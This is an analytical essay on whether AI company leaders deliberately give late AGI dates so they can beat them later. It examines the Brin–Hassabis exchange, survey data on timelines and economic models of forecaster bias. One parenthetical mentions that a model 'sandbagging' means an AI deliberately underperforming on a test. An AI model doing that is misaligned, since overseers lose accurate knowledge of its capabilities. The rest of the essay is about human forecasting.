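# Sandbagging of AI timelines: whether stated AGI dates are deliberately late, and how to test it

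## The accusation, and what an AGI date is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but the heads of AI companies publicly give dates for it, and those dates carry some weight because the speakers can see their own laboratories' unreleased work. Sandbagging means deliberately giving a later date than the speaker privately expects, so that he can be seen to beat it. On 20 May 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin jokingly accused Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, of sandbagging.

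The two men were on stage at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference. Alex Kantrowitz, who hosts the Big Technology Podcast, had come to interview Hassabis alone, but Brin joined them at the last minute, as Kantrowitz (2025) recounts in *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*. With about four minutes left, Kantrowitz moved to quick questions and asked whether AGI would come before or after 2030. He called it "kind of an under-over question", after the bet in which a bookmaker sets a number and the bettor only picks a side. Brin complained about the choice of 2030, then said "I'm going to say before". Hassabis said "I'm just after". Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025) reports the same two answers.

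Brin probably made the next remark, "Stop sandbagging", although the only source for the exact wording is an unofficial transcript on The Singju Post, which attributes it to Hassabis. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that Brin joked that Hassabis was "sandbagging", and the next line in the transcript, "We need that this week", sounds like the same person still talking, and like a boss. The transcript also seems to get at least one other speaker wrong. When Kantrowitz asks Hassabis about a photograph Hassabis had posted, the answer appears under Brin's name, but Kantrowitz's own edited version attributes it to Hassabis.

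Brin was plainly joking. He had told the audience earlier that his day-to-day work was to "torture people like Demis". He never explained what he meant by sandbagging, and journalists supplied the explanation. The next day, a host of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork told Hassabis in an interview that Brin had accused him of "artificially pushing out your estimates so that you could under promise and over deliver". A reporter also described the accusation as "intentionally downplaying timelines to later overdeliver". Both are fair readings of the slang, but the motive, which is the serious part of the accusation, came from the press.

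### Hassabis's reply

In Hard Fork's *Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis on Living in an A.I. Future* (2025), the host asked Hassabis what he or Brin knew that the other didn't, since both presumably see the same internal information and roadmaps. Hassabis replied that the two dates were hardly different. He said his own had been "pretty consistent" since he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, when the founders took AGI to be roughly a twenty-year mission. (The Decoder's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says AI is both overhyped and underhyped* also describes a twenty-year project ending around 2030.) He said that nobody can predict precisely that far ahead or knows how many more breakthroughs AGI will take, so he held a probability distribution with most of its mass between five and ten years out. He also sets a high bar for what counts as AGI.

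He neither disputed the host's account of the joke nor confessed to anything. Either an honest forecaster or a sandbagger could have given this exact reply.

Hassabis's answer of "just after" 2030 is weak evidence against the charge. Five to ten years from May 2025 runs from mid-2030 to mid-2035, so his answer is at the early edge of his own range. If he wanted to give a deliberately late date, he could have said late 2032, the middle of that range. The evidence is weak because Kantrowitz's question pulled any answer towards 2030, and because "most of the mass" leaves room for a good deal of probability before the range begins. A year later Hassabis still broadly expected AGI around 2030, with 2029 now a possibility, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

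The two answers could be only a few months apart, so they are weak evidence of the significant tension VentureBeat saw in Google's strategy.

### Which AGI?

The two men may have been dating different events. Axios says AGI is commonly understood as AI that "matches or surpasses most human capabilities", without specifying which humans. On stage, Hassabis distinguished AI that can do what a typical person can do from AGI, which he thinks people conflate. The first would matter enormously to the economy, and he calls it a very important milestone. But he reserves the term AGI for a system that can do everything the human brain's architecture makes possible, which means the whole range of what the best people in history did with it, such as the work of Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie.

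He also wants AGI to be consistent. He said that anyone using a chatbot in May 2025 could find an obvious flaw within minutes, such as a mistake in high-school mathematics, whereas it should take a team of experts a couple of months to find one in an AGI. On Hard Fork, he added invention as a criterion. He said that proving a conjecture is pretty good, but coming up with one as important as the Riemann hypothesis (an unproved claim that bears on how prime numbers are distributed) is much harder.

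Brin offered no definition. He called AGI "a little bit of a spectrum", in Kantrowitz's version, and not a completely precise thing.

A system that can do everything the best human minds have done can also do what a typical person does, so the higher standard cannot be met before the lower one. Two people who agree about the technology will therefore give different dates if they use different standards, and the one with the higher standard will sound more cautious. Comparing two AGI dates, or one person's date with the eventual outcome, requires knowing what each speaker would count as AGI.

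### A timeline, and the dates people draw from it

Even if the definition of AGI is settled, we still need to say what a date stands for. Hassabis was right that a thoughtful forecaster has a probability distribution in mind, with some chance that AGI comes next year, some chance that it comes the year after, and so on, with a tail that runs far into the future. That distribution is the forecaster's timeline. Their private belief is the timeline they would report if only accuracy were at stake, and their stated date is the single date or range they give in public.

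Forecasters usually describe a timeline with percentiles. The 20th percentile is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will have arrived. The median is the 50th percentile, the date by which that chance is 50%.

Take an invented forecaster whose median is 5 years from now, whose 20th percentile is about 3 years and whose 80th is about 8.3. (He is not a stand-in for Hassabis or Brin.) One simple curve with those values is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve. The chance that AGI arrives within t years is then

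P(T ≤ t) = Φ(ln(t / 5) / 0.6)

where T is the waiting time, Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve and 0.6 sets the spread. The curve is lopsided, as timelines tend to be: AGI cannot arrive before today, but it can be delayed for decades. His 80th percentile is thus more than three years above the median, and his 20th only two years below it.

Now a journalist asks him for a date. He has several honest ones to choose from.

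| What he says | What he is reporting | Chance, in his view, that AGI comes sooner |
|---|---|---|
| "It could be here in three years" | roughly his 20th percentile | about 20% |
| "My best guess is five years" | his median | 50% |
| "I'd be surprised if it took more than eight years" | a little under his 80th percentile | about 78% |

A headline will quote only the number, so "three years" and "eight years" look like a disagreement between two people, or like one person changing his mind, when both came from a single unchanged belief. "Best guess" is also ambiguous, because people use it for the peak (the most likely moment of arrival), the median and the average. On this curve the peak is about 3.5 years away, the median is 5 and the average is 6.

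So a date can sound late without being false. If our forecaster says "eight years" and makes clear that he means a date he is fairly sure of, he has told the truth. If he lets his listeners think eight years is his even-odds date, he has misled them by three years, and if he did so in order to beat the date later, he has done what the accusation describes.

The usual phrases make it hard to tell which of these has happened, because each leaves out a different part of the distribution:

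- "By 2030" gives a deadline with no probability attached. It isn't even clear whether the deadline is the start of the year or the end. Had our forecaster held his belief on the day of the Google session, he would have put the chance of AGI at about 45% before 2030 began and about 58% before it ended.
- "Around 2030" gives a centre and no width. Our forecaster could fairly say "around five years", yet he sees only about a 26% chance that AGI arrives within a year either side of that.
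- "Five to ten years" gives a range, but not how much of the probability lies inside it. For our forecaster it is about 38%, with half of his probability falling before the range even starts. Hassabis did better here, since he said that his range held most of the mass.

Public AGI dates rarely come with a stated probability, but some do. Marketing AI Institute's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Reveals His Vision for the Future of AI* summarizes another of Hassabis's interviews as "A 50/50 Shot at AGI by 2030". If that summary is fair, 2030 is his median date.

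Kantrowitz's under-over question loses the most information, because it reduces the whole distribution to one word. Our forecaster, who gives AGI before 2030 a 45% chance, would have to answer "after". A colleague whose median was six months earlier would give it about 52% and answer "before". On stage they would seem to be on opposite sides, though they barely disagree. Brin and Hassabis may have differed no more than this, and Hassabis more or less said so.

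The date a forecaster gives also depends on his definition of AGI. Suppose our forecaster's five years refer to a machine that matches a typical person, and he thinks meeting Hassabis's higher standard will take exactly two years more. His median for the higher standard is then seven years, so he can give either number without having changed his mind.

### Too late and too early

A forecast date is too late if the event happens before it, and too early if the date passes and the event has not happened. If AGI by Hassabis's own definition arrives in 2028, his forecast of "just after" 2030 will have been about two years too late.

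If AGI arrived before the forecaster's stated date, that would not show that he had sandbagged. His stated five years is his median, so he sees a 50% chance that AGI arrives sooner. He also sees a 20% chance that it arrives within about three years. If it does, his date will have been too late even though he stated it honestly. If he had named eight years as a safe date, he would have put the chance of an earlier arrival above 75%.

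The charge of sandbagging is about the gap between a forecaster's stated date and his private belief. An outsider can see the stated date and, eventually, the outcome, but not the belief. The questions are what the forecaster must have believed and intended for the charge to be correct, and what evidence could show this to an outsider.

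## What counts as sandbagging, and what only resembles it

The word comes from games. A poker player sandbags when he holds a strong hand but bets weakly, so that the others stay in and add to the pot. A golfer sandbags by claiming a worse handicap than he deserves. Political Dictionary's *Sandbagging* traces the general sense of pretending to be weak to the 1970s. Its earliest example is a 1976 line from *Cycle World* about a racer some people suspected of holding back during practice.

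In business, sandbagging means forecasting less than you expect to achieve, which makes the result look better. Corporate Finance Institute's *What is Sandbagging?* describes an employee who offers his manager 5% more sales next quarter when he knows he can manage 10%. Senior managers do the same when they tell analysts to expect lower earnings than the managers themselves expect.

The poker player wants to fool an opponent and take his money, while the salesman wants to fool his manager and then impress him. Brin's joke, as the Hard Fork host explained it, was about the salesman's kind of sandbagging, so that is the kind to define. (AI researchers also say that a model is sandbagging when it deliberately underperforms on a test, which is a different matter.)

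### Four conditions

A person is sandbagging his AGI date if all of these are true:

- He has a private belief about when AGI will arrive.
- The date he states is later than the answer his belief gives to the question.
- He knows that it is later.
- He states it so that AGI will arrive before the date and he will look good.

The words "to the question" matter because someone with a single timeline can honestly give several dates, depending on what is asked, and even professionals lose track of which quantity a question asked for. The Forecasting Research Institute runs an expert panel on AI called LEAP, and asked its members what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress best matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. According to a comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report first presented this as the probability of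 the scenario itself, then went back to the original wording after criticism. Predicting what other experts will say differs from predicting AI progress, and the institute confused the two without meaning to deceive anyone.

Suppose the invented forecaster from earlier, whose median is five years and whose 80th percentile is a little over eight, runs a laboratory. He is sandbagging if a journalist asks for his even-odds date and he says eight years because he wants the headlines when his laboratory reaches AGI in five.

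The charge of sandbagging would fail, for different reasons, if any one of several details were different. If he has never thought about the matter and eight is just the number that came to mind, he is guessing. If the journalist had asked for a date he could be fairly sure of, eight years would be about right. If he misheard her and thought she had asked for that, he has made a mistake. And if he says eight years because he doesn't want to frighten anyone, he is deceiving his listeners, but not so that he can beat the date.

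The speaker in that last case is still dishonest, so ruling out sandbagging does not show that a speaker was telling the truth.

Whether a forecast is sandbagged doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. If AGI takes twelve years, the laboratory head was still sandbagging when he said eight, because he expected it sooner.

A speaker might also have mixed motives, such as wanting to look good later and wanting to avoid alarming people now. A reasonable test is whether he would have given an earlier date if he had not hoped to beat the date he gave. If so, the date was late partly because of that hope, and the charge of sandbagging is fair.

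### Late dates with other explanations

A forecaster who is very unsure can sound late without misreporting anything. A colleague of our forecaster might have the same median of five years but twice the spread (1.2 instead of 0.6 in the earlier formula). If both give a date by which they are 80% sure AGI will arrive, our forecaster says about eight years and the colleague says nearly fourteen. But the colleague also gives AGI a 22% chance of arriving within two years, compared with our forecaster's 6%, because a wider spread puts more probability on both very early and very late dates.

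Honest error is a more common reason for a late date. A 2022 survey of 738 AI researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later, a larger group's answers to the same question put the date at 2047. If such machines arrive in 2035, both dates will have been far too late, but it is hard to see what any of those researchers could have gained by it, since no one gets credit for beating the median of a survey.

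Forecasting errors can also come from habit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, describes a tendency for forecasters to put AGI roughly 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked, though the finding rests on a limited dataset. Someone with this habit will predict AGI too early for decades. If AGI does arrive, their last few forecasts will turn out to have been too late, though they intended neither error.

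Some speakers answer a request for a forecast with a commitment. A builder who expects to finish a kitchen in five weeks may promise it in seven, because he will be held to the date and his customer would rather have a safe one than one with an even chance of being missed. Listeners can mistake such a commitment for a prediction. The Google session moved from forecast to commitment within seconds. After Hassabis gave his date, Kantrowitz told him "No pressure", Hassabis said he would have to go back and work harder, and Brin said "I can ask for it. He needs to deliver it", according to The Singju Post. They were joking, but the joke only makes sense if "just after 2030" is a delivery date. Someone who has to deliver has a reason to allow extra time, and can do so openly without deceiving anyone.

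Stating a late date to seem respectable isn't sandbagging, because the speaker doesn't want to beat the date. Suppose a professor privately expects AGI in 2030 but tells a newspaper 2045, because her colleagues think anyone who says 2030 is a crank. She has knowingly stated a later date than she believes, and her readers are as badly misinformed as the laboratory head's. But if AGI arrives in 2030 she will look foolish, and she is betting that it is better to look foolish later than now. Her misstatement is still arguably worse for the public than a joke about under-promising suggests.

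People with short timelines can also keep quiet. An engineer who expects AGI within two years and turns down every interview has stated no date, so there is nothing to compare with his belief. But if enough people like him stay silent, public dates will lean late even if everyone who gives one is sincere. Selection can also make dates lean early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field.

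### One milestone, two descriptions

Of the things that resemble sandbagging, a stricter definition of AGI, such as Hassabis's, causes the most confusion. The survey mentioned above shows that a small change in definition can move a date by decades.

In October 2023 the research organisation AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published the results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025. They asked about full automation in two ways, and gave the two questions to different groups:

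| | Tasks | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be feasible | machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | machines do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Number who answered | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task, it is hard to name an occupation they can't do. Yet the even-odds dates for machines doing every task and every occupation are 69 years apart, and the gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

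Grace and colleagues say they do not know why answers to the two questions differ. If both questions describe the same event, the gap looks like an effect of wording, but the questions also differed in other ways. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first had to give dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may well make full automation seem further off.

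*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* more confidently treats the gap as a framing effect. It also accidentally illustrates the problem by misstating the tasks question. The standard it quotes, under which machines carry out most human professions about as well as a typical person, is much easier than the one in the survey. A large gap would be unsurprising under that standard.

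The form of the question also affects the answer. Half of the respondents were asked for the year by which machines would reach a milestone with a stated probability, and half for the probability that they would reach it by a stated year. For the tasks question, the even-odds date was 17 years away when respondents were asked for a year and 34 years away when they were asked for a probability. Kantrowitz's "before 2030 or after 2030?" is closer to the second form, which drew the later answers. This probably doesn't explain Hassabis's answer, since he gave no probability on stage and had his own range in mind, but comparing his date with someone else's still requires checking what each interviewer asked.

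The 2023 survey is weak evidence of what researchers expect today, because the respondents answered three years ago and the even-odds date for tasks had just moved 13 years in one year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a newer round of questions, from April and May 2026. The 2023 survey is useful here because two groups of researchers, drawn from the same pool at the same time, gave dates many decades apart. If two people had given those dates in public, somebody would have accused the one with the later date of sandbagging.

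A strict definition of AGI is innocent only if the speaker announces it and sticks to it. A laboratory head would be sandbagging if he gave a late date based on a very high standard, let his audience assume a lower one, and then claimed to be early when his laboratory met the lower one. Hassabis explained his standard to the audience before Kantrowitz asked for the date, which counts in his favour. To claim an early arrival in this way, he would have to abandon a definition he gave in public.

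### Who can over-deliver

People who accuse AI forecasters of sandbagging tend to skip a step. Over-delivering requires something to deliver.

In older uses of the word, such as in golf and sales, the person who makes the prediction is also the person who performs. Psychologists use the word in the same way. Gibson and Sachau (2000), in *Sandbagging as a Self-Presentational Strategy*, define it as falsely predicting or faking one's own inability in order to reduce the pressure to perform and set a low baseline for comparison. In two of their studies, participants predicted their own performance on a task.

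Social Science Space's *Managing expectations* (2012) gives a courtroom example. In 1999 Britain's Crown Prosecution Service presented charges against Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, in support of his extradition. Observers suggested that the prosecutors had at first understated their evidence, and one described the effect as "devastating" once the full case came out. The prosecutors could do this because they held the evidence. A newspaper reporter who had predicted a feeble case would have been mistaken rather than sandbagging.

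An outside forecaster of AGI is in the reporter's position. If an academic with no stake in any laboratory says 2040 and AGI arrives in 2030, her forecast was wrong by ten years, and she gets no credit for the early arrival. She may have had other reasons for naming a late date, as the professor did, but she can't have been planning to beat it. The accusation of sandbagging therefore only makes sense against people who build or sell the technology.

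Even a builder gets credit only for what his own laboratory builds. If a rival reaches AGI in 2028, Hassabis will have lost the race and misjudged its length instead of beating his date. Losing would hurt Google, because Brin had told the same audience that "we fully intend that Gemini will be the very first AGI", referring to its family of AI models. A salesman who sandbags his quota doesn't run this risk, because nobody else can fill it. A deliberately late AGI date is therefore riskier than the business analogy suggests.

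It also matters whom the speaker could hope to fool. In one of the experiments by Gibson and Sachau, people who scored high on a scale of sandbagging tendencies were more likely to predict poor results to someone evaluating them, but only if that person had no information about their earlier performance. The public can't see a laboratory's unreleased models, so it resembles the uninformed evaluator. Brin, who by his own account was in the building with the Gemini teams nearly every day, does not. If Hassabis was sandbagging, the target was the audience and not the man who accused him. (This is only an analogy. The study was about people predicting their own scores on a task, not executives discussing a technology.)

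### Hard cases

A chief executive's median estimate for AGI is five years away. When asked "When?", he gives his 80th percentile, which is a little over eight years. It's unclear whether he has stated a later date than the question called for, because "When?" doesn't specify a percentile. But most listeners will probably hear a best guess, and he probably knows that.

It is fine to quote an 80% date if it is labelled as one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 survey and recommends against reducing it to a single even-odds year. His preferred short summary combines the tasks and occupations answers, and gives a 20% date of 2048 and an 80% date of 2103, both labelled. Without the label, readers could mistake an 80% date for an even-odds one. In the original analysis, the 80% date for tasks was 2110, which is close to the even-odds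 date for occupations.

If the executive doesn't say which percentile his eight-year estimate represents, whether he is sandbagging depends on his motive. Social Science Space reports two standard explanations for why people understate their abilities: insurance against failure, and a chance to impress. An executive who only wants insurance would be just as happy if AGI arrived on the exact day he named. He has been careless with his listeners, or worse, but he isn't trying to beat the date. An executive who picked eight years because he expects to beat it four times out of five, and wants the applause, is sandbagging. A partial test would be to see which percentile he uses when he has nothing to deliver, for example when someone asks how long a competitor will take. If he gives his median for the competitor and his 80th percentile for himself, a general habit of caution can't explain the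 difference, though he could still be after either insurance or applause.

A speaker who has half persuaded himself is harder to classify. Suppose a laboratory head first gave a later date than he believed, for effect, then repeated it in fifty interviews, and now more or less believes it. A commenter on *Simultaneously Right and Wrong*, a LessWrong post, asks about a similar case. If a man sincerely asserts a low estimate of his own intelligence and isn't aware of lying, isn't that enough to say that he believes it on at least one level?

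It probably is, and in that sense the laboratory head is no longer sandbagging. But if he tells interviewers eight years while hiring staff and ordering computers on the assumption that it will be five, then five is closer to what he would report if only accuracy were at stake. He may be more or less aware that he is overstating, and the charge of sandbagging is stronger or weaker accordingly. If he has fully persuaded himself, he has a bias, though one with discreditable origins. Calling that sandbagging too would make the word useless, because every convenient mistake would then count as a lie.

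The last case is real. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced two "internal goals": an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal". Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces his post.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its intern goal "according to our measurements". By an intern it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results. In the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI described its measurements as preliminary.

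OpenAI's 2026 goal for an AI research intern was a target, not a forecast. Forecasters should revise a date that starts to look wrong, whereas people trying to meet a target that starts to look out of reach work harder, spend more or cut something else. Hitting a target on time is therefore weak evidence that anyone predicted the date well. Journalists easily confuse the two. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* described the plans as aims, but by the time the company declared success, eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* described Altman as "predicting" the two systems.

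A target can still be sandbagged. To show that this one was, someone would need evidence that OpenAI privately expected its intern well before September 2026 and chose the later month so as to beat it. The public facts don't suggest this, since the company announced success in the month it had named. Someone managing expectations would say "We may totally fail", but so would an honest person with an ambitious goal.

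Another weakness in the case is that Altman's post did not define an intern, and OpenAI set the target, supplied the definition and took the measurements. A company in that position can meet its target on time by building faster or by being lenient about what counts as meeting it. Nothing shows that OpenAI was lenient, but outsiders have no independent completion date to compare with the target.

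OpenAI has published something closer to a belief about its second goal, "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. *Built for broad benefit* describes an "internal belief" that by then AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, alongside its own staff. That sounds less ambitious than the goal, though OpenAI gives no probability for "may" and doesn't say how large a "significant fraction" is. If the two do differ, the public goal is more ambitious than the internal belief, whereas a company that was sandbagging would make its public goal less ambitious than its belief.

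## Who gains from a late date and who from an early one

Outsiders can't see what a laboratory head privately believes, so people who suspect him of sandbagging usually argue from motive. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If AGI arrives before his stated date, he gets credit.
2. If the date passes without AGI, he loses more than he would have gained by beating it.
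3. He can see both of these things coming.
4. So he states a later date than he believes.

The third premise is easy to accept. Whether the other two hold depends on who is speaking. Even if all three are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because they ignore the immediate disadvantages to the speaker of giving a late date. If there were none, he should say 2100, which he would be almost certain to beat. Nobody running a laboratory says 2100, presumably because investors and recruits prefer a laboratory that expects to reach AGI soon.

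A forecaster's best date to state can shift by years depending on which error is penalized more, even if his belief stays the same. Take the invented forecaster from earlier, whose median is five years. Suppose the penalty for each year AGI arrives after his date is three times the penalty for each year it arrives before. The date that minimizes his expected penalty is then his 75th percentile, about seven and a half years. If the penalties are reversed, it is his 25th percentile, a little over three years.

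That calculation includes no reward for beating the date. The second premise alone is enough to produce a late date, but only as insurance. The charge of sandbagging holds only if the first premise is also true and influenced him.

### Four speakers

| | If AGI comes before the date | If the date passes without AGI | What a late date costs now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory head | credit, provided his own laboratory built it | embarrassment, and harder questions from investors | money and recruits |
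| Academic | no credit | colleagues remember | little, and it may help her standing |
| Safety researcher | no credit, and perhaps blame for complacency | a reputation for scaremongering | his work looks less urgent |
| Anonymous forecaster | nothing | nothing | nothing |

The motive argument fits only the laboratory head, and not very well. When a company gives analysts a low earnings forecast, the actual results come out within months. An AGI date is years away, and the speaker can revise it in every interview or dispute whether a given system counts as AGI. A missed date may therefore harm him much less than the second premise implies.

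Academics and safety researchers (people who work on keeping advanced AI from doing harm) may well give dates earlier or later than they believe, but not in order to beat those dates. Anonymous forecasters have no reason to misstate their dates, so their answers are a useful comparison, though they also have little reason to think hard.

### What economists know about forecasters with reputations

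Economists have worked out in some detail how reputation affects professional forecasters of growth and interest rates. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) starts with a forecaster who wants to seem well informed. He knows the consensus, as everyone does, and also has private information. His honest forecast is a weighted average of the two.

Suppose the consensus puts AGI 15 years away, a forecaster's private information suggests 5, and he gives the two equal weight. His honest estimate is then 10 years. If he reports that and his audience believes he is being honest, they can work out that his private information suggested 5. When AGI arrives, they will judge how well informed he was by how close that 5 was to the actual date. Because he expects AGI in year 10, he would rather they think his private information suggested 10. To give that impression,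 he has to say 12.5 years, the midpoint between 10 and the consensus of 15.

So he moves his stated date towards the consensus, which here makes it later. If the consensus were 5 years and his private information pointed to 15, he would still expect 10 but would say seven and a half. Concern for reputation therefore made a professor's stated date later in 2023, when fellow researchers typically thought full automation was decades away, but it could make a company head's date earlier, because other company heads all talk about the next few years.

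This works only while the audience is naive. Once people expect shading, they correct for it. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the forecasts are then no longer biased, but they are vague and carry less information than honest ones would. A range like "five to ten years" would suit such a forecaster, but it would equally suit an honest one who is uncertain.

*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2023) tested the reputation theory in a laboratory experiment. As the theory predicts, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, plausibly because a weak consensus influences them less. This suggests that reputation may distort AGI dates less than it distorts forecasts of next year's growth.

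Contests create the opposite incentive. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, ask what happens when publicity goes to whoever turns out to be right. For example, 100 forecasters might all see a 20% chance of AGI before 2030, 50% during the 2030s and 30% later, and those who name the right period share a prize. If all 100 say "the 2030s", each can expect 0.5% of the prize. Anyone who switches to "before 2030" has a 20% chance of taking all of it, which is worth forty times as much. Forecasters keep switching until 20 say "before 2030", 50 say "the 2030s" and 30 say "later", when no one can gain by switching again. A reader would see three camps even though all 100 forecasters believe the same thing.

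There is some evidence that forecasters' incentives affect their forecasts. Laster and colleagues studied twenty years of growth forecasts in *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a newsletter that surveys professional forecasters. Those working for banks and industrial companies, which need accuracy, stayed closest to the consensus. Independent forecasters, who gain most from favourable publicity, strayed furthest. The business press also had good reason to celebrate the winner and leave the worst performer alone, so that firms would keep taking part. If reporters treat AGI dates the same way, a wrong date does little harm to a forecaster's reputation, and the second premise of the motive argument is wrong.

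In Ottaviani and Sørensen's version of the contest, forecasters give too much weight to their private information in order to stand out. A laboratory head who has seen encouraging unreleased results would then name too early a date. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, contests and plain bias in a single model. This is probably closer to the laboratory head's position, since he faces all three at once.

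However, these models fit a laboratory head only loosely. Ottaviani and Sørensen's basic model assumes that forecasters can't affect the outcome and don't care what listeners do with the forecast, but he is trying to bring about the event he forecasts and cares a lot what investors and governments do.

A 1990 study by the economist Takatoshi Ito, which Laster and colleagues describe, may be a closer comparison. Ito found that exchange-rate forecasts leaned towards whatever would benefit the forecaster's employer. He called this "wishful expectations" and did not settle whether the forecasters were fooling others or themselves.

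Forecasters can also be biased without any obvious gain. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025) describes a study of economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey. When a Republican was president, Republican-affiliated forecasters predicted 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more growth than Democratic-affiliated ones, and were less accurate than they were under Democratic presidents. The study attributes this to partisan optimism, so these forecasters apparently believed their numbers. The head of an AI laboratory may likewise believe an AGI date that suits his company.

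### Reasons to sound late, or to say nothing

Someone with a short timeline may have good reasons to hide it. In November 2019 a participant in an online discussion about AI risk listed reasons why safety researchers who expected AGI soon might not say so publicly:

- They don't want to look like extremists, or to have critics quote the strangest part of their estimate in order to dismiss the rest.
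- They could look like "fear mongering crooks" who want funding.
- Frightening people could cause them stress, put talented people off the field, or make listeners rationalize the danger away.
- To justify a short timeline they would have to point to the technical approaches that worry them, which might speed those approaches up.
- If companies or governments became convinced that AGI was near, they might race for it.
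- A researcher who sees none of his peers publishing such estimates may suspect that they know a reason not to, and keep quiet as well.

The author called these "mere intuitions and wild speculations" and admitted to having had very little contact with established safety researchers, so the list is a set of hypotheses. It includes one piece of evidence for the fear of looking like a crook. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published an article about AI that quoted an anonymous senior AI researcher. The researcher called Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about advanced AI, "a professional scare monger". Etzioni later apologized to Bostrom. Another participant doubted the premise, arguing that people tend to exaggerate risks rather than play them down, and that a scary opinion might even be "cool" among safety researchers.

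The fear of looking like a crank has probably weakened since 2019, when a researcher who expected AGI within about ten years could expect skepticism. By 2025, Brin could say on stage that AGI would arrive "before" 2030. This greater acceptance of early dates may also have increased the fear of starting a race, because more people with money now listen to such predictions.

Company heads who want to avoid regulation have another possible motive for giving a late date. If AGI is twenty years away, legislators can leave it to their successors, but if it is three years away, they may feel they have to act.

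But most of these motives explain silence better than they explain a late date, and none of them involves wanting to beat one.

### The opposite charge

In her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*, Jessica Taylor accused the AI world of the reverse of sandbagging. She argued that people gain money and status by predicting short timelines, so the public hears dates that are too early.

People seeking funding gain from an early date, because optimistic entrepreneurs raise more money than pessimistic ones and an AI project looks more valuable if AI is close. Critics of company heads usually make a similar point, that they have to hype their technology to investors. Taylor's main example is the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The early date helped bring in 1.3 billion euros from the European Union before the project, in her account,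 failed.

She also points to the fear of falling behind. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build artificial intelligence. In response, American companies formed a research consortium and the Defense Department started a large programme of its own. Ten years later, as the Japanese project fizzled out, some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had overstated the threat to win government support. So fear of a race might keep a safety researcher quiet, but it can also lead someone who wants funding to exaggerate a rival's progress.

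Taylor's third argument is that some norms about how to criticize AI protect the story that AI is coming soon, because a critic has to supply his own route to AGI before anyone will listen. For example, when the psychologist Gary Marcus criticized deep learning (the method behind modern AI), some researchers replied that he should offer an alternative or take his case to scientific conferences instead of the press. This is her weakest argument. One of the researchers she quoted objected that he had been arguing about something else, and Taylor added a note saying that he publicly agreed with Marcus on the technical point.

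Taylor blamed motivated reasoning and, despite her title, did not claim that most of these people were consciously lying. She described her evidence as highly suggestive rather than proof. One of the best replies criticized her use of the word "scam". If it covers honest people whose reasoning is biased, the commenter wrote, it covers nearly everybody, and Taylor would presumably object if someone applied it to her.

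The same commenter said he could imagine an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines, and argued that evidence shouldn't change anyone's mind if they would find it whether or not the claim is true. Others suggested reasons for such a bias. One pointed out that prominent researchers were calling AGI distant at the time, and that many in the field, especially those who had lived through the "AI winters" when funding collapsed, worried about what would happen when the hype ended, so for them a long timeline was the respectable one. Another suggested that the most comfortable position was that AGI is far off but today's AI will be hugely profitable, because this attracts money without raising frightening questions.

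Taylor answered that she could not have written an equally compelling essay on the other side without lying. She added that both sides in a court can make a case without the two cases being equally strong. She was right, but a court hears both sides before deciding, and her essay presented only one.

Her conclusion has aged badly. She warned that people were being duped, and cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years. That period ends in 2029, so the executives may still be wrong, but their answer looks much more plausible than it did. Six years later, one participant in the original discussion said that she had been much too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, and that the boosters, "whatever their incentives", had been right about the direction. People with strong reasons to exaggerate can still be right, so their incentives alone don't show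 that their forecasts are wrong.

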